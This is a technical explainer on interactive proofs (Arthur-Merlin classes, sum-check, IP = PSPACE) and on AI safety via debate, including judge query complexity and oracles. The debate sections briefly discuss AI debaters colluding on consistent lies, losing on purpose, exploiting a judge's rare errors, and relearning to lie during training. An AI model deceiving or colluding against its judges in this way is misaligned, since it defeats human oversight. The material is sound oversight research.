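AM[k] is the class of problems with a public-coin protocol of k messages, starting with Arthur, and AM means AM[2]. Babai proved that AM[k] = AM for every constant k ≥ 2. *Arthur-Merlin Games* (Beame and Phelps-Goodman, 2004) proves this by swapping adjacent messages. Wherever Merlin speaks just before Arthur, Arthur can speak first instead, so Arthur–Merlin–Arthur becomes Arthur–Arthur–Merlin. Consecutive messages from the same party count as one, which leaves Arthur–Merlin.

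The swap uses the same trick as the proof that MA lies in AM. Arthur tosses the coins for many copies of the game in advance, and Merlin must send the same message in all of them. The number of copies has to grow with the length of Merlin's message, so each swap lengthens the messages by a polynomial factor. The messages stay polynomial in length after a constant number of swaps, but they could become exponentially long if the number of swaps grows with the input.

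Babai and Moran avoid part of this growth by having Arthur pick one copy at random after Merlin has moved in all of them, then continuing only with that copy. This lets them halve the number of messages even when that number grows with the input, so AM[2t] = AM[t] for any polynomial t of at least 2. Repeating the halving a fixed number of times removes any constant factor, but it does not reduce n messages to two.

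With polynomially many messages, public-coin protocols reach all of PSPACE. A constant number almost certainly does not suffice, because AM lies in Π2, so the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Babai and Moran also report an oracle, found by Aiello, Goldwasser and Håstad, relative to which protocols with a growing number of messages solve problems outside the polynomial hierarchy. They thought it plausible that even polynomially many messages would not be enough for coNP, the class of problems whose *no* answers have short proofs, but the theorem that IP = PSPACE soon refuted this.

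### Graph isomorphism is probably not NP-complete

Graph isomorphism is in NP, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it or proved it NP-complete. The public-coin protocol gives strong evidence that it is not NP-complete. If it were, non-isomorphism would be complete for coNP, and since non-isomorphism is in AM, all of coNP would be in AM. Merlin could then prove a yes answer to any Σ2 question, "is there an x such that for all y …?", by sending x and settling the remaining coNP question with two more messages, one from Arthur and one from himself. This Merlin–Arthur–Merlin protocol collapses to AM, which lies in Π2, so all of Σ2 would be in Π2.

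Every Σ2 question would then also be a Π2 question, and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. A formula with ten alternating quantifiers could be rewritten with two. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos first proved that coNP ⊆ AM has this consequence, and Babai and Moran derived it from the collapse of constant rounds with the short argument above. The result is conditional because nobody has ruled out a collapse of the hierarchy, though hardly anyone expects one. Babai's 2016 algorithm, which solves graph isomorphism in quasi-polynomial time (slightly more than polynomial), also supports the conclusion that the problem is not NP-complete. If it were, every problem in NP would have an algorithm about that fast.

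### MA and AM in AI papers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use MA in its technical sense in their work on doubly-efficient debate, for tasks in which a debater proposes a solution and a randomized computation with access to human judgement can check it. They keep this class of problems but change the procedure: Arthur would run the whole check, whereas their judge examines only the place where a second debater says it goes wrong.

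In interpretability research, a Merlin–Arthur classifier is a network that must classify an input from a small part chosen by another network, which may be helpful or hostile. The order of messages matches MA, and the terms completeness and soundness come from the same theory. But Arthur is a trained network that usually tosses no coins. Researchers measure completeness and soundness as averages over a data set, and they test soundness only against the hostile networks they have managed to train. Under the definition of MA, Arthur must usually reject any given proof of any false claim. A measured soundness of 95% on images therefore does not place any problem in MA, and the theorems of this section do not apply to these classifiers because they rely on fresh coins to reduce the error.

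The name AM can also mislead, because some authors use it for all problems with public-coin proofs, however many rounds the proofs take. Under that convention AM equals PSPACE, but as used here it is a class just above NP.

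## How can one prover convince a weak verifier of any PSPACE claim?

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that until the end of 1989, theorists generally believed interactive proofs could prove little beyond NP. Nobody knew how a prover could convince a verifier that a formula has no satisfying choice. Babai describes in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* how this belief was overturned within a month. On 27 November Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that several provers, questioned separately, can prove the value of a matrix's permanent. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs, and computing it is as hard as counting the satisfying choices of a formula. On 13 December Nisan, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff announced that one prover is enough. Toda had proved that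 same year that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy can be solved with an oracle for counting, so their protocol covered the whole hierarchy. Babai suspects that more than a dozen people then raced to extend it to PSPACE. Adi Shamir was first, announcing his result on 26 December in an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE".

The equation IP = PSPACE combines two theorems. The first is that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. The second, which is harder to prove, is that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof.

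### Why IP lies inside PSPACE

An algorithm can decide whether x is in L without a prover by calculating the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept x. By the definition of IP, this probability is at least 2/3 if x is in L and at most 1/3 if it is not.

The calculation uses the tree of conversations from the proof about parallel repetition. *IP=PSPACE* (Kumar and Gupta, 2020) counts accepting coin strings instead of multiplying probabilities, which also handles secret coins. For each finished conversation, the algorithm counts the coin strings that would have made the verifier send exactly these messages and then accept. It then works back to the root, taking the largest count where the prover speaks and adding the counts where the verifier speaks. Dividing the count at the root by the total number of coin strings gives the best prover's probability of success.

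In the graph protocol on four points there are 48 coin strings, one for each choice of graph and renumbering. If both graphs are paths, four strings lead to each of the 12 possible messages H, and either answer is right for two of them. The root count is therefore 12 × 2 = 24, and 24/48 is the soundness error of 1/2 found earlier. If one graph is instead a star, all the strings that lead to a given H have the same right answer, so the root count is 48 and the prover always succeeds.

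The tree of possible conversations is far too large to store. A conversation of 100 messages with 100 bits each can go in 2^10,000 ways. But the algorithm can explore one branch at a time, keeping only the current conversation and one running count per level. No count exceeds the number of coin strings, so each count needs only about one bit per coin the verifier tosses. The search takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

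The same search finds the best next message at any point, so a prover with polynomial memory and enough time does as well as one with unlimited power. Babai traces the containment to earlier work by Papadimitriou. *IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006) dates that work to 1983, two years before interactive proofs were defined.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

For the other direction, it helps to start with counting. Suppose the prover claims that a formula with n variables has exactly k satisfying assignments. A protocol for such claims also covers the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignments, which is the case k = 0. The verifier can't try all 2^n assignments, and a list of the satisfying ones may be exponentially long.

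Arithmetization replaces the formula with a polynomial. Each variable stays as it is, and the logical operations become arithmetic:

- "not A" becomes 1 − a,
- "A and B" becomes ab,
- "A or B" becomes a + b − ab.

If a and b are 0 or 1, each expression gives the right truth value. The last rule follows from the other two, because "A or B" means that A and B are not both false, and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab.

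The formula (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ ¬(x1 ∧ x3) becomes

f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1x3).

On the eight 0/1 inputs, f is 1 for the satisfying choices and 0 for the others. The satisfying choices are 010, 011, 100 and 110, so the eight values add up to 4. We can therefore restate a claim about how many choices satisfy a formula as a claim about a sum.

The polynomial also has values at points that aren't truth assignments. At (5, 10, 7), for example, f is (5 + 10 − 50)(1 − 35) = 1190. The verifier will use values like this to catch a lying prover.

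Multiplying out the polynomial f could produce exponentially many terms, so the verifier keeps f in factored form, which is about as long as the formula, and plugs in numbers when it needs a value. Babai notes that the degree of f can't exceed the formula's length.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so that numbers stay short. The prime has to be larger than any possible count, since modulo 3 a count of 4 would look the same as a count of 1. With n variables, a prime above 2^n is enough. Such a prime can be chosen with about n bits, so arithmetic modulo p is fast. The example below uses p = 101.

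### Two polynomials rarely agree

The protocol depends on the fact that two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d over a field agree on at most d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. For each root r of the difference, we can divide by X − r, which lowers the degree by one, and this can happen at most d times.

A nonzero polynomial modulo a prime has at most as many roots as its degree, because the numbers modulo a prime form a field. This can fail for other moduli. Modulo 8, the polynomial X² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots, 1, 3, 5 and 7.

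If someone sends a wrong polynomial of degree at most d, a random point modulo p therefore fails to reveal the mistake with probability at most d/p. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to polynomials in many variables, where d is the total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. The proof uses induction on the number of variables. If x1^k is the highest power of x1, its coefficient is a polynomial in the other variables of degree at most d − k, which is zero at a random point with probability at most (d − k)/p. If the coefficient isn't zero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in x1, which is zero at a random point with probability at most k/p. The two bounds add up to d/p. The algorithm for comparing algebraic expressions in the discussion of BPP uses this version, while the sum-check protocol needs only the one-variable case.

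### The sum-check protocol

The prover claims that f adds up to S over all 0/1 values of x1, …, xn. Let di be the degree of f in xi. The protocol has one round per variable, and Wu's *The sum-check protocol* describes round i as follows.

1. The prover sends a polynomial gi(X) in one variable. An honest prover calculates it by fixing the earlier variables to the verifier's random numbers, leaving xi open as X, and adding up f over all 0/1 values of the later variables.
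2. The verifier checks that gi has degree at most di and that gi(0) + gi(1) equals the current claim. In the first round the current claim is S.
3. The verifier picks a random number ri from 0 to p − 1 and sends it. The new current claim is gi(ri).

After the last round, the verifier calculates f(r1, …, rn) itself and accepts if the result equals the current claim. The verifier needs the formula written out to do this, which is one reason the proof fails for computations that consult an oracle.

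In the example, the prover claims that S = 4. It calculates its first message by adding up f for the four 0/1 values of x2 and x3:

X + X(1 − X) + 1 + (1 − X) = 2 + X − X².

This polynomial equals 2 at both X = 0 and X = 1, because two of the satisfying choices have x1 = 0 and two have x1 = 1. Suppose the verifier's random numbers are 5, 10 and 7. The run then looks like this, modulo 101.

| Round | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random number | New claim |
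|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | −18, or 83 |
| 2 | 86 + 12X | 86 + 98 = 184, or 83 | 10 | 206, or 4 |
| 3 | 66 + 74X | 66 + 39 = 105, or 4 | 7 | 584, or 79 |

The verifier now works out f(5, 10, 7) = 1190 from the formula. Since 1190 = 11 × 101 + 79, this is 79 modulo 101, and the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that S = 5. It can't send 2 + X − X², because that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it has to send a false polynomial. A good choice is 37 + 32X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 37 and 69, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the first check passes. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at 2 and 68. If the verifier picks either number, the current claim becomes true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and win.

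If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend 96, although the true value is 83. In round 2 the prover sends 86 + 25X, which passes the check. The verifier then picks the random number 10, so the prover has to defend 33 instead of 4. In round 3 the prover sends 66 + 2X, which also passes, and the verifier picks the random number 7, which gives 80. The verifier computes 79 from the formula and rejects.

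### How often a lie gets through

Kalai (2025), in *The Sum-Check Protocol*, proves soundness one round at a time. If the current claim is false, the true polynomial would fail the verifier's check, so the prover must send a different one. That polynomial agrees with the true one on at most di points, and so the next claim is also false except with probability di/p. The verifier always catches a claim that is still false at the end, because it calculates the final value itself. Adding up the chances of escape over all rounds gives a soundness error of at most

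(d1 + d2 + … + dn)/p.

In the example the degrees are 2, 1 and 1, so the verifier accepts a claim of 5 with probability at most 4/101, or 3.96%. The best cheating prover succeeds slightly less often, 3.91% of the time, because it needs a later chance only when the earlier ones fail.

The soundness error shrinks as the prime grows, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the protocol to reduce it. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables, the degrees add up to at most 1,200. With a 128-bit prime, the soundness error is below 10^(−35), and the prover sends at most 1,300 numbers of 128 bits, about 21 kilobytes.

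The random numbers can be public, but the prover must not know one before sending the polynomial that it will test. A prover that knew the first number would be 5 could falsely claim S = 5 and send 25 + 57X − X². This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, which is 5 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 83, the same as the true polynomial's. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would accept the false claim.

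The verifier also needs numbers other than 0 and 1. Kalai compares the protocol with a simpler one, in which the prover states the sum for x1 = 0 and the sum for x1 = 1, and the verifier picks one of the two at random to pursue. A prover that falsely claims 5 could state 2 and 3. The verifier picks the false half with probability 1/2 and has to guess right again in each later round, so with three variables it catches the lie only one time in eight. With 100 variables the chance is 2^(−100). Choosing from more numbers improves the verifier's chances because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong at 0 or 1 is also wrong at nearly every other point.

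Lund and colleagues developed the idea for permanents, in a slightly different form. Suppose the prover has stated the permanents of two r-by-r matrices C and D, and at least one of the values is wrong. The permanent of C + X(D − C) is a polynomial in X of degree at most r, which equals the permanent of C at X = 0 and that of D at X = 1. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks it at 0 and 1, then picks a random value of X, which leaves one matrix to check instead of two. Since the permanent of a large matrix is a weighted sum of permanents of smaller ones, the verifier can repeat this until a single number is left. Babai and Fortnow, and independently Shamir, later applied the method directly to formulas, which gives the sum-check protocol above.

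### From counting to alternating quantifiers

To handle any PSPACE claim, the prover has to prove that a formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Quantifiers also have arithmetic versions. If the expression inside a quantifier has value a at y = 0 and b at y = 1, "for all y" becomes ab and "there exists y" becomes a + b − ab. Applying these operations from the innermost quantifier outwards gives 1 for a true formula and 0 for a false one.

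Take the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z x ∧ (y ∨ z),

which is true, since the Existential player wins by setting x and z to 1. Without its quantifiers it becomes f = x(y + z − yz). The innermost quantifier, ∃z, turns this into x + xy − x²y. The quantifier ∀y then multiplies the value at y = 0, which is x, by the value at y = 1, which is 2x − x². The result is 2x² − x³. Finally, ∃x combines the values at 0 and 1, which are 0 and 1, and gives 1.

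The sum-check protocol would work here almost unchanged if the degrees stayed small. The degree in x has grown from 1 to 3 in two steps. "For all" multiplies two polynomials, which can double the degree in every variable that is still open, and in this version "there exists" can do the same. With n variables, the degree in xi can reach 2^(n−i), according to lecture notes from National Taiwan University (2021). For the first of 100 variables that is 2^99, which would mean more coefficients than the prover could ever send.

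The solution uses the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1. The quantifiers only ever look at a polynomial's values at 0 and 1, so the prover and verifier may replace it with any other polynomial that has the same values there. Linearization replaces P(x) with

(1 − x)P(0) + xP(1),

the straight line through the values at 0 and 1. Written Lx, it turns 2x² − x³ into x. After each quantifier, the protocol linearizes every variable that is still open, so the degree never has a chance to build up. For the example this gives the chain

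∃x Lx ∀y Lx Ly ∃z f.

In general f needs linearizing too, but here it already has degree 1 in each variable.

In each round the verifier removes one operation, starting from the left. A quantifier works as in sum-check, except that the verifier combines the values at 0 and 1 with a product or with a + b − ab instead of adding them. In a linearization step, the variable already has a value, say x = 5. The prover treats x as a variable again and sends the polynomial q(X) from before linearization. The verifier checks that (1 − 5)q(0) + 5q(1) equals the current claim, then gives x a new random value. Keeping 5 would be unsafe, because the prover already knows it and could send a false polynomial that is correct at 5.

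Here is a full run modulo 101, with negative numbers left as they are.

| Operation | Prover's message | Verifier's check | New value | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃x | X | 0 + 1 − 0 × 1 = 1 | x = 5 | 5 |
| Lx | X² | (1 − 5) × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5 | x = 8 | 64 |
| ∀y | 8 | 8 × 8 = 64 | y = 3 | 8 |
| Lx | 4X − 3X² | (1 − 8) × 0 + 8 × 1 = 8 | x = 2 | −4 |
| Ly | 2 − 2X | (1 − 3) × 2 + 3 × 0 = −4 | y = 6 | −10 |
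| ∃z | 12 − 10X | 12 + 2 − 12 × 2 = −10 | z = 4 | −28 |

At the end, the verifier calculates f(2, 6, 4) = 2 × (6 + 4 − 24) = −28 and accepts. The degree bounds for the six messages are 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 9, so the soundness error is at most 9/101.

Kumar and Gupta calculate that a formula with n variables and m clauses of three literals needs n(n + 3)/2 rounds, with a soundness error of at most (3mn + n²)/p. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, this gives 5,150 rounds and an error below 10^(−13) with a 64-bit prime. The prime doesn't have to exceed 2^n here, because the starting value is always 0 or 1.

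Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, kept the degrees low in a different way. He rewrote the formula with extra variables, giving each open variable a new name after every "for all", so that no variable is open across more than two of them. He also translated "there exists" into a plain sum. A true formula then has a positive value that may be enormous, so the prover has to name a prime that doesn't divide it. Linearization comes from Shen (1992), a three-page simplification printed directly after Shamir's article in the *Journal of the ACM*. Most courses now teach Shen's version.

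TQBF is complete for PSPACE, so this protocol covers every PSPACE question. It uses public coins and always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, so every language in IP has a proof with both properties. Every language in IP also has an interactive proof for the opposite question, because a PSPACE algorithm can reverse its answer. The definition of IP alone does not guarantee this.

### What the honest prover has to compute

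The verifier in these protocols does little work, but the honest prover does far more. In the sum-check protocol for a formula with 100 variables, the prover must compute several coefficients or values for its first message, each by summing over the 2^99 assignments to the other 99 variables. At a billion assignments per second, one such sum takes about 20 trillion years. The prover may find shortcuts for particular formulas, but nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in general.

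The honest prover has to compute more than the answer. Suppose a solver has established that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The first polynomial is then 0 at X = 0 and at X = 1, but it can take other values elsewhere, and the verifier will ask about a random point such as X = 5. The prover then has to add up values of f that have no logical meaning and that the solver had no reason to calculate. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the honest prover has to compute permanents, which is as hard as any counting problem in #P. Babai listed as an open question whether a less powerful prover, somewhere in the polynomial hierarchy, could prove every claim in coNP.

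The protocol for PSPACE takes even more computation. For a computation that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the prover in the classical proof must run for at least about 2^(S log S) steps, according to *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which calls this proof "completely impractical". If a program runs for a million steps in 1,000 bits of memory, proving its result this way would take about 2^10,000 steps, leaving constants aside, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Rerunning the program would take a fraction of a second. Later protocols reduce the honest prover's work to a polynomial in T for some kinds of computation.

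This matters when the prover is an AI model, as in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). The theorem's soundness guarantee applies to any model, because it covers every possible prover. Completeness is the problem, because the honest prover must compute a function that no physical machine could compute on large inputs. A truthful model in this role would fail to prove true claims, so the verifier would reject them along with the false ones.

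Even a model with enough computing power to act as the prover would have to get every message exactly right. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) gives an example modulo 7 with the polynomial x1 + x2, whose sum over 0/1 inputs is 4. The prover claims this correct sum and sends the correct first message, but in the second round it sends 4X instead of 5 + X. The values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, so the check passes. At the random point 3, however, the prover's polynomial gives 5 and the verifier's own calculation gives 1, so the verifier rejects a true claim because of one wrong message.

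## Why does a debate between two unbounded provers also reach PSPACE?

A verifier who checks a long sum by repeatedly splitting it in half and following one half at random almost never catches a lie. The sum-check protocol fixes this with polynomials. Debate instead keeps the halving and adds a second prover, who knows which half is false and wins by pointing to it.

### Playing the formula

Irving and colleagues prove that for every language in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play in a debate of polynomially many steps always gives the right answer. The proof is two lines long because the game on quantified formulas is already a debate. The judge translates the input into a TQBF formula, Alice plays the Existential player and Bob the Universal player, and the judge declares Alice the winner if the values they choose make the formula true. Alice can force a win exactly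 when the right answer for the input is yes.

For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the debate takes 100 one-bit moves. Shen's single-prover protocol takes 5,150 rounds on the same formula and leaves a small chance of error. The debate judge uses no random bits or prime modulus, and never errs when both debaters play perfectly.

With a single prover, a verifier without coins can decide only problems in NP, because the prover can predict every question and send all the answers at once. Alice can't do that in a debate, because Bob chooses his moves to beat her. If half of the 100 variables are his, she would have to write down replies to 2^50 sequences of his moves.

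### One rung per message

Shorter debates reach smaller complexity classes. Irving and colleagues list these classes in increasing order and pair each with a way of training a model. In the table, H is the judge's program and q is the question.

| Messages | What the debate decides | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
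| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ2 | two-round games |
| n, fixed | ∃x0 ∀x1 … H(q, x0, x1, …) | Σn | n-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with the number of messages growing with q | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The holiday question shows what the second message adds. Suppose the judge can compare any two destinations but can't survey them all. Alice can win only by naming the best destination, because Bob can beat any other choice by naming a better one. The judge makes only one comparison, however many destinations there are.

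Allowing more than two messages in an Arthur–Merlin protocol adds no power, as long as the number is fixed. In a debate, each extra message probably does add power, because otherwise two neighbouring levels of the polynomial hierarchy would be equal and all the higher levels would collapse into them, though nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

For PSPACE, Irving and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. They regard it as a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice can't tell whether an opening move is good, but can check that both sides followed the rules and count the final score.

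### Counting primes by halving

Debate can also settle a count without translating it into a formula. Suppose Alice claims there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, when there are actually 11. In each round she splits the disputed range in half and states a count for each half. The judge checks that the counts add up to her previous claim, and Bob picks which half to dispute.

| Disputed range | Alice's claim | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
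|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 27 |

Alice has now claimed that 27 is prime. The judge tests this one number, finds that it is 3 × 9, and Bob wins. If Alice had started with 11 and told the truth throughout, her claim about every half would have been correct, and Bob would have ended up disputing a number that she had classified correctly.

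The debate is a binary search for the false entry in a list that nobody writes out. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate lasts 100 rounds, and the judge does 100 additions and one primality test. The honest debater still has to know the true counts, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite for computing them takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers.

Alice and Bob can use the same halving to settle a claim about a long computation, by disputing its midpoints. For a program that runs for a million steps in 1,000 bits of memory, this takes 20 rounds, and Alice writes about 20,000 bits in total. An honest debater only has to run the program, whereas the honest prover in the classical single-prover proof needs time that grows at least exponentially with the program's memory.

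Irving and colleagues note that the method fails if the steps involve chance. Alice could then choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in the question would prevent this, but they doubt practical debaters could learn to play the resulting game.

### Alternating machines

The mathematics of this debate is older than interactive proofs. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines with two kinds of branches. The machine accepts at an existential branch if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, and at a universal branch if all of them do. Polynomial-time machines with only existential branches decide exactly the problems in NP. If existential branches are Alice's moves and universal branches are Bob's, the machine accepts exactly when Alice has a winning strategy.

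Chandra and colleagues prove that alternating machines running in polynomial time decide exactly the languages in PSPACE. The halving argument shows that these machines can decide every language in PSPACE. A machine with S bits of memory can run for a number of steps exponential in S, so about S halvings reduce the claim to a single step. The alternating machine writes down a midpoint of about S bits at each halving, so all the halvings together take about S² steps.

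Irving and colleagues write DEBATE = PSPACE, but their theorem shows only that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. The other direction, that debate can decide nothing outside PSPACE, comes from Chandra and colleagues, who search the tree of possible computations one branch at a time, as in the proof that IP lies inside PSPACE. Limiting how often the two kinds of branch may alternate gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which lie between P and PSPACE.

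### Provers in separate rooms

*Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) also studies competing provers, but in a refereed game, where the verifier tosses secret coins and questions each prover privately. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) credits this model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz and summarizes the known results. A single round, with one question to each prover and one answer from each, gives exactly PSPACE, whereas two public messages reach only Σ2. With polynomially many rounds, refereed games give exactly EXP.

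Debates and refereed games differ in what the provers know. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) describes PSPACE in terms of polynomial-length games with perfect information, in which both players see everything, as in Go. In a refereed game, each prover has to answer without seeing the other's conversation with the verifier. The class drops to PSPACE if the verifier's coins are public, according to the entry on refereed games in *Class Description*. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, the protocol for EXP also depends on arithmetization, so it uses the algebra that debate avoids.

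Chandra and colleagues prove that EXP is the class of problems that alternating machines can solve with polynomial memory. These problems correspond to games in which each position is short to write down but play may last exponentially long. Two debaters could never finish such a game in front of a judge, but a refereed game can determine the winner in polynomially many rounds.

### What the honest opponent has to do

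The guarantee for debate has two parts:

- If x ∈ L, Alice has a strategy that wins against everything Bob can do.
- If x ∉ L, Bob has a strategy that wins against everything Alice can do.

The first part corresponds to completeness and the second to soundness, but they are the same statement with the players exchanged. In a single-prover proof, soundness holds against every prover without anyone having to help the verifier. In a debate, a false claim fails only if Bob plays his winning strategy. Kol and Raz include this condition in their definitions by assuming that one of the two competing provers follows the protocol, though the verifier may not know which.

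In the prime example, a single mistake by Bob can make the judge accept a false claim. If he disputes the range 0–15 in the first round, he is disputing a true count of 6, so Alice can tell the truth from then on and the judge accepts her false total of 12. If Bob picked the right half 99% of the time, independently in each round, he would get through 100 rounds without a mistake only 37% of the time. In the sum-check protocol, a mistake by the honest prover can make the verifier reject a true claim but not accept a false one.

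Bob must also try to win. Two provers who cooperate can get any claim accepted, because one can lose on purpose. This is why Irving and colleagues want a game in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. They considered rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, but the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Bob also needs enough computing power to find the false half, and the theorem assumes it is unlimited.

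The judge must be reliable too. Suppose the judge mistakes one composite number for a prime, and Alice knows which one. She claims one prime too many and, in every round, puts the extra prime in the half that contains this number. Bob has to pick that half because the other count is true, so the debate ends at the number the judge gets wrong. A single error among 2^100 numbers can let a false claim pass, even though the judge would look almost perfect on a random sample.

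Irving and colleagues conclude from their complexity analogy only that, in theory, the limit could be the capacity of the models and our ability to train them, rather than the supervision a judge can give. Whether debate works with people depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they leave to experiments. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find perfect play or keep it. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because nobody tells any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

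### How much of the debate the judge has to read

Irving and colleagues observed that a judge who can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time could, in theory, still settle every PSPACE question. *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function on n-bit inputs as the fewest bits that a judge who uses no randomness must read to answer correctly on every input when the honest debater plays perfectly. The count includes bits of both the input and the transcript, but the transcript can be any length.

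The main theorem is that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the algorithm may also use a polynomially long advice string that depends only on the input's length.

The proof has the debaters argue over the judge's own computation. Any polynomial-time judge can be written as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits. After the original debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in this circuit. Bob then names one gate that he says is wrong, or points out that the final output goes against Alice. The judge checks only the gate Bob names, reading its name, its claimed value and its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates this takes log2(m) + 3 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

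In the other direction, a judge who reads at most a·log2(n) bits can look at fewer than n^a different positions across all possible answers. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge never reads, which makes the debate polynomially long, and the advice string can list which position the judge reads next after each possible set of answers.

This counting also gives a lower bound. If the answer can depend on any bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, so it must read at least log2(n) bits. For an input of a million bits, this is 20. The construction needs 43 bits for such inputs if the judge's circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, so the number is still small but depends on the judge's program. The paper concludes that around 20 bits are enough, however hard the problem is, because it leaves out the constant in O(log n).

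Tossing coins hardly helps, since a judge allowed to err a third of the time still has to read at least log2(n) − 3 bits. This bound includes the bits the judge reads from the input. If only transcript bits are counted, a 1993 result shows that a judge who tosses coins can decide every PSPACE question by reading a constant number of them.

Improving the lower bound would be hard. A proof that some problem in NP requires log2(n) + 6 bits would show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates, and the best known lower bound for any explicit problem is about 5n.

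Turning these numbers into hours of human work requires further assumptions. The debaters need unlimited computing power and must know the judge's circuit, but nobody can write down a person's judgement as a circuit. Reading one bit may take a long time if that bit is a person's answer to a difficult question. The paper's open problems include debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings the debaters can't see, and questions about human values.

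## Why do debate papers ask whether a result survives an oracle?

The judge in a debate theorem is a program that stands for a person. Nobody can write down a formula for how people answer questions, so debate papers let the program call an oracle O wherever it would ask a person. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes a long legal contract. Human judgement decides whether each passage is correct, but having someone read the whole contract for a single training label would cost too much. The judge therefore has to check the contract while asking people only a few questions.

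A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party gets the same oracle. IP^O is IP with an oracle O that both the prover and the verifier can query, and PSPACE^O is PSPACE with queries to the same oracle. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because IP^O and PSPACE^O differ for some O.

### Where the sum-check proof breaks

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at random field points. Suppose the formula is x1 ∧ O(x1, x2), where O takes two bits and returns one. Arithmetization turns "and" into a product but has no rule for O, since the verifier has no formula for it. If the random numbers are 5 and 10, the verifier needs O(5, 10), but O has values only at 00, 01, 10 and 11. Likewise, a person can say whether a contract is fair with or without a penalty clause, but the question is meaningless if the variable for "has a penalty clause" equals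 5.

Mathematically, it is easy to fill in the missing value. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with O on the four inputs, and at (5, 10) it equals

36·O(0,0) − 40·O(0,1) − 45·O(1,0) + 50·O(1,1).

But the verifier needs all four answers to calculate this. With 100-bit queries the sum has 2^100 terms, and changing any one answer changes the total. The prover could supply the total, but the verifier couldn't check it. Using a second sum-check to check it would end with the verifier needing the value of the same polynomial at another random point. Giving O arbitrary values at the other field points doesn't help either, because the soundness argument needs a low-degree polynomial and arbitrary values almost never fit one.

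Fortnow (1994), in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, also argues that the algebra is why IP = PSPACE does not hold relative to every oracle. He shows how to extend any oracle to a larger one that also answers questions about such polynomials, and proves that IP = PSPACE holds relative to the larger oracle. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani had suggested a different reason, that a verifier can check an NP proof by looking at only a few bits at a time, but not once there is an oracle. Fortnow replies that this kind of checking fails only because the checker has no time to write out a long query. If the checker may instead point to a query already written in the proof, the checking works relative to every oracle.

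### Claims that one prover cannot prove

No proof of IP = PSPACE can work with every oracle, even if it avoids polynomials. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) prove that IP^O differs from PSPACE^O with probability 1 when O is a random oracle, which answers yes or no to each string according to a fair coin toss made in advance.

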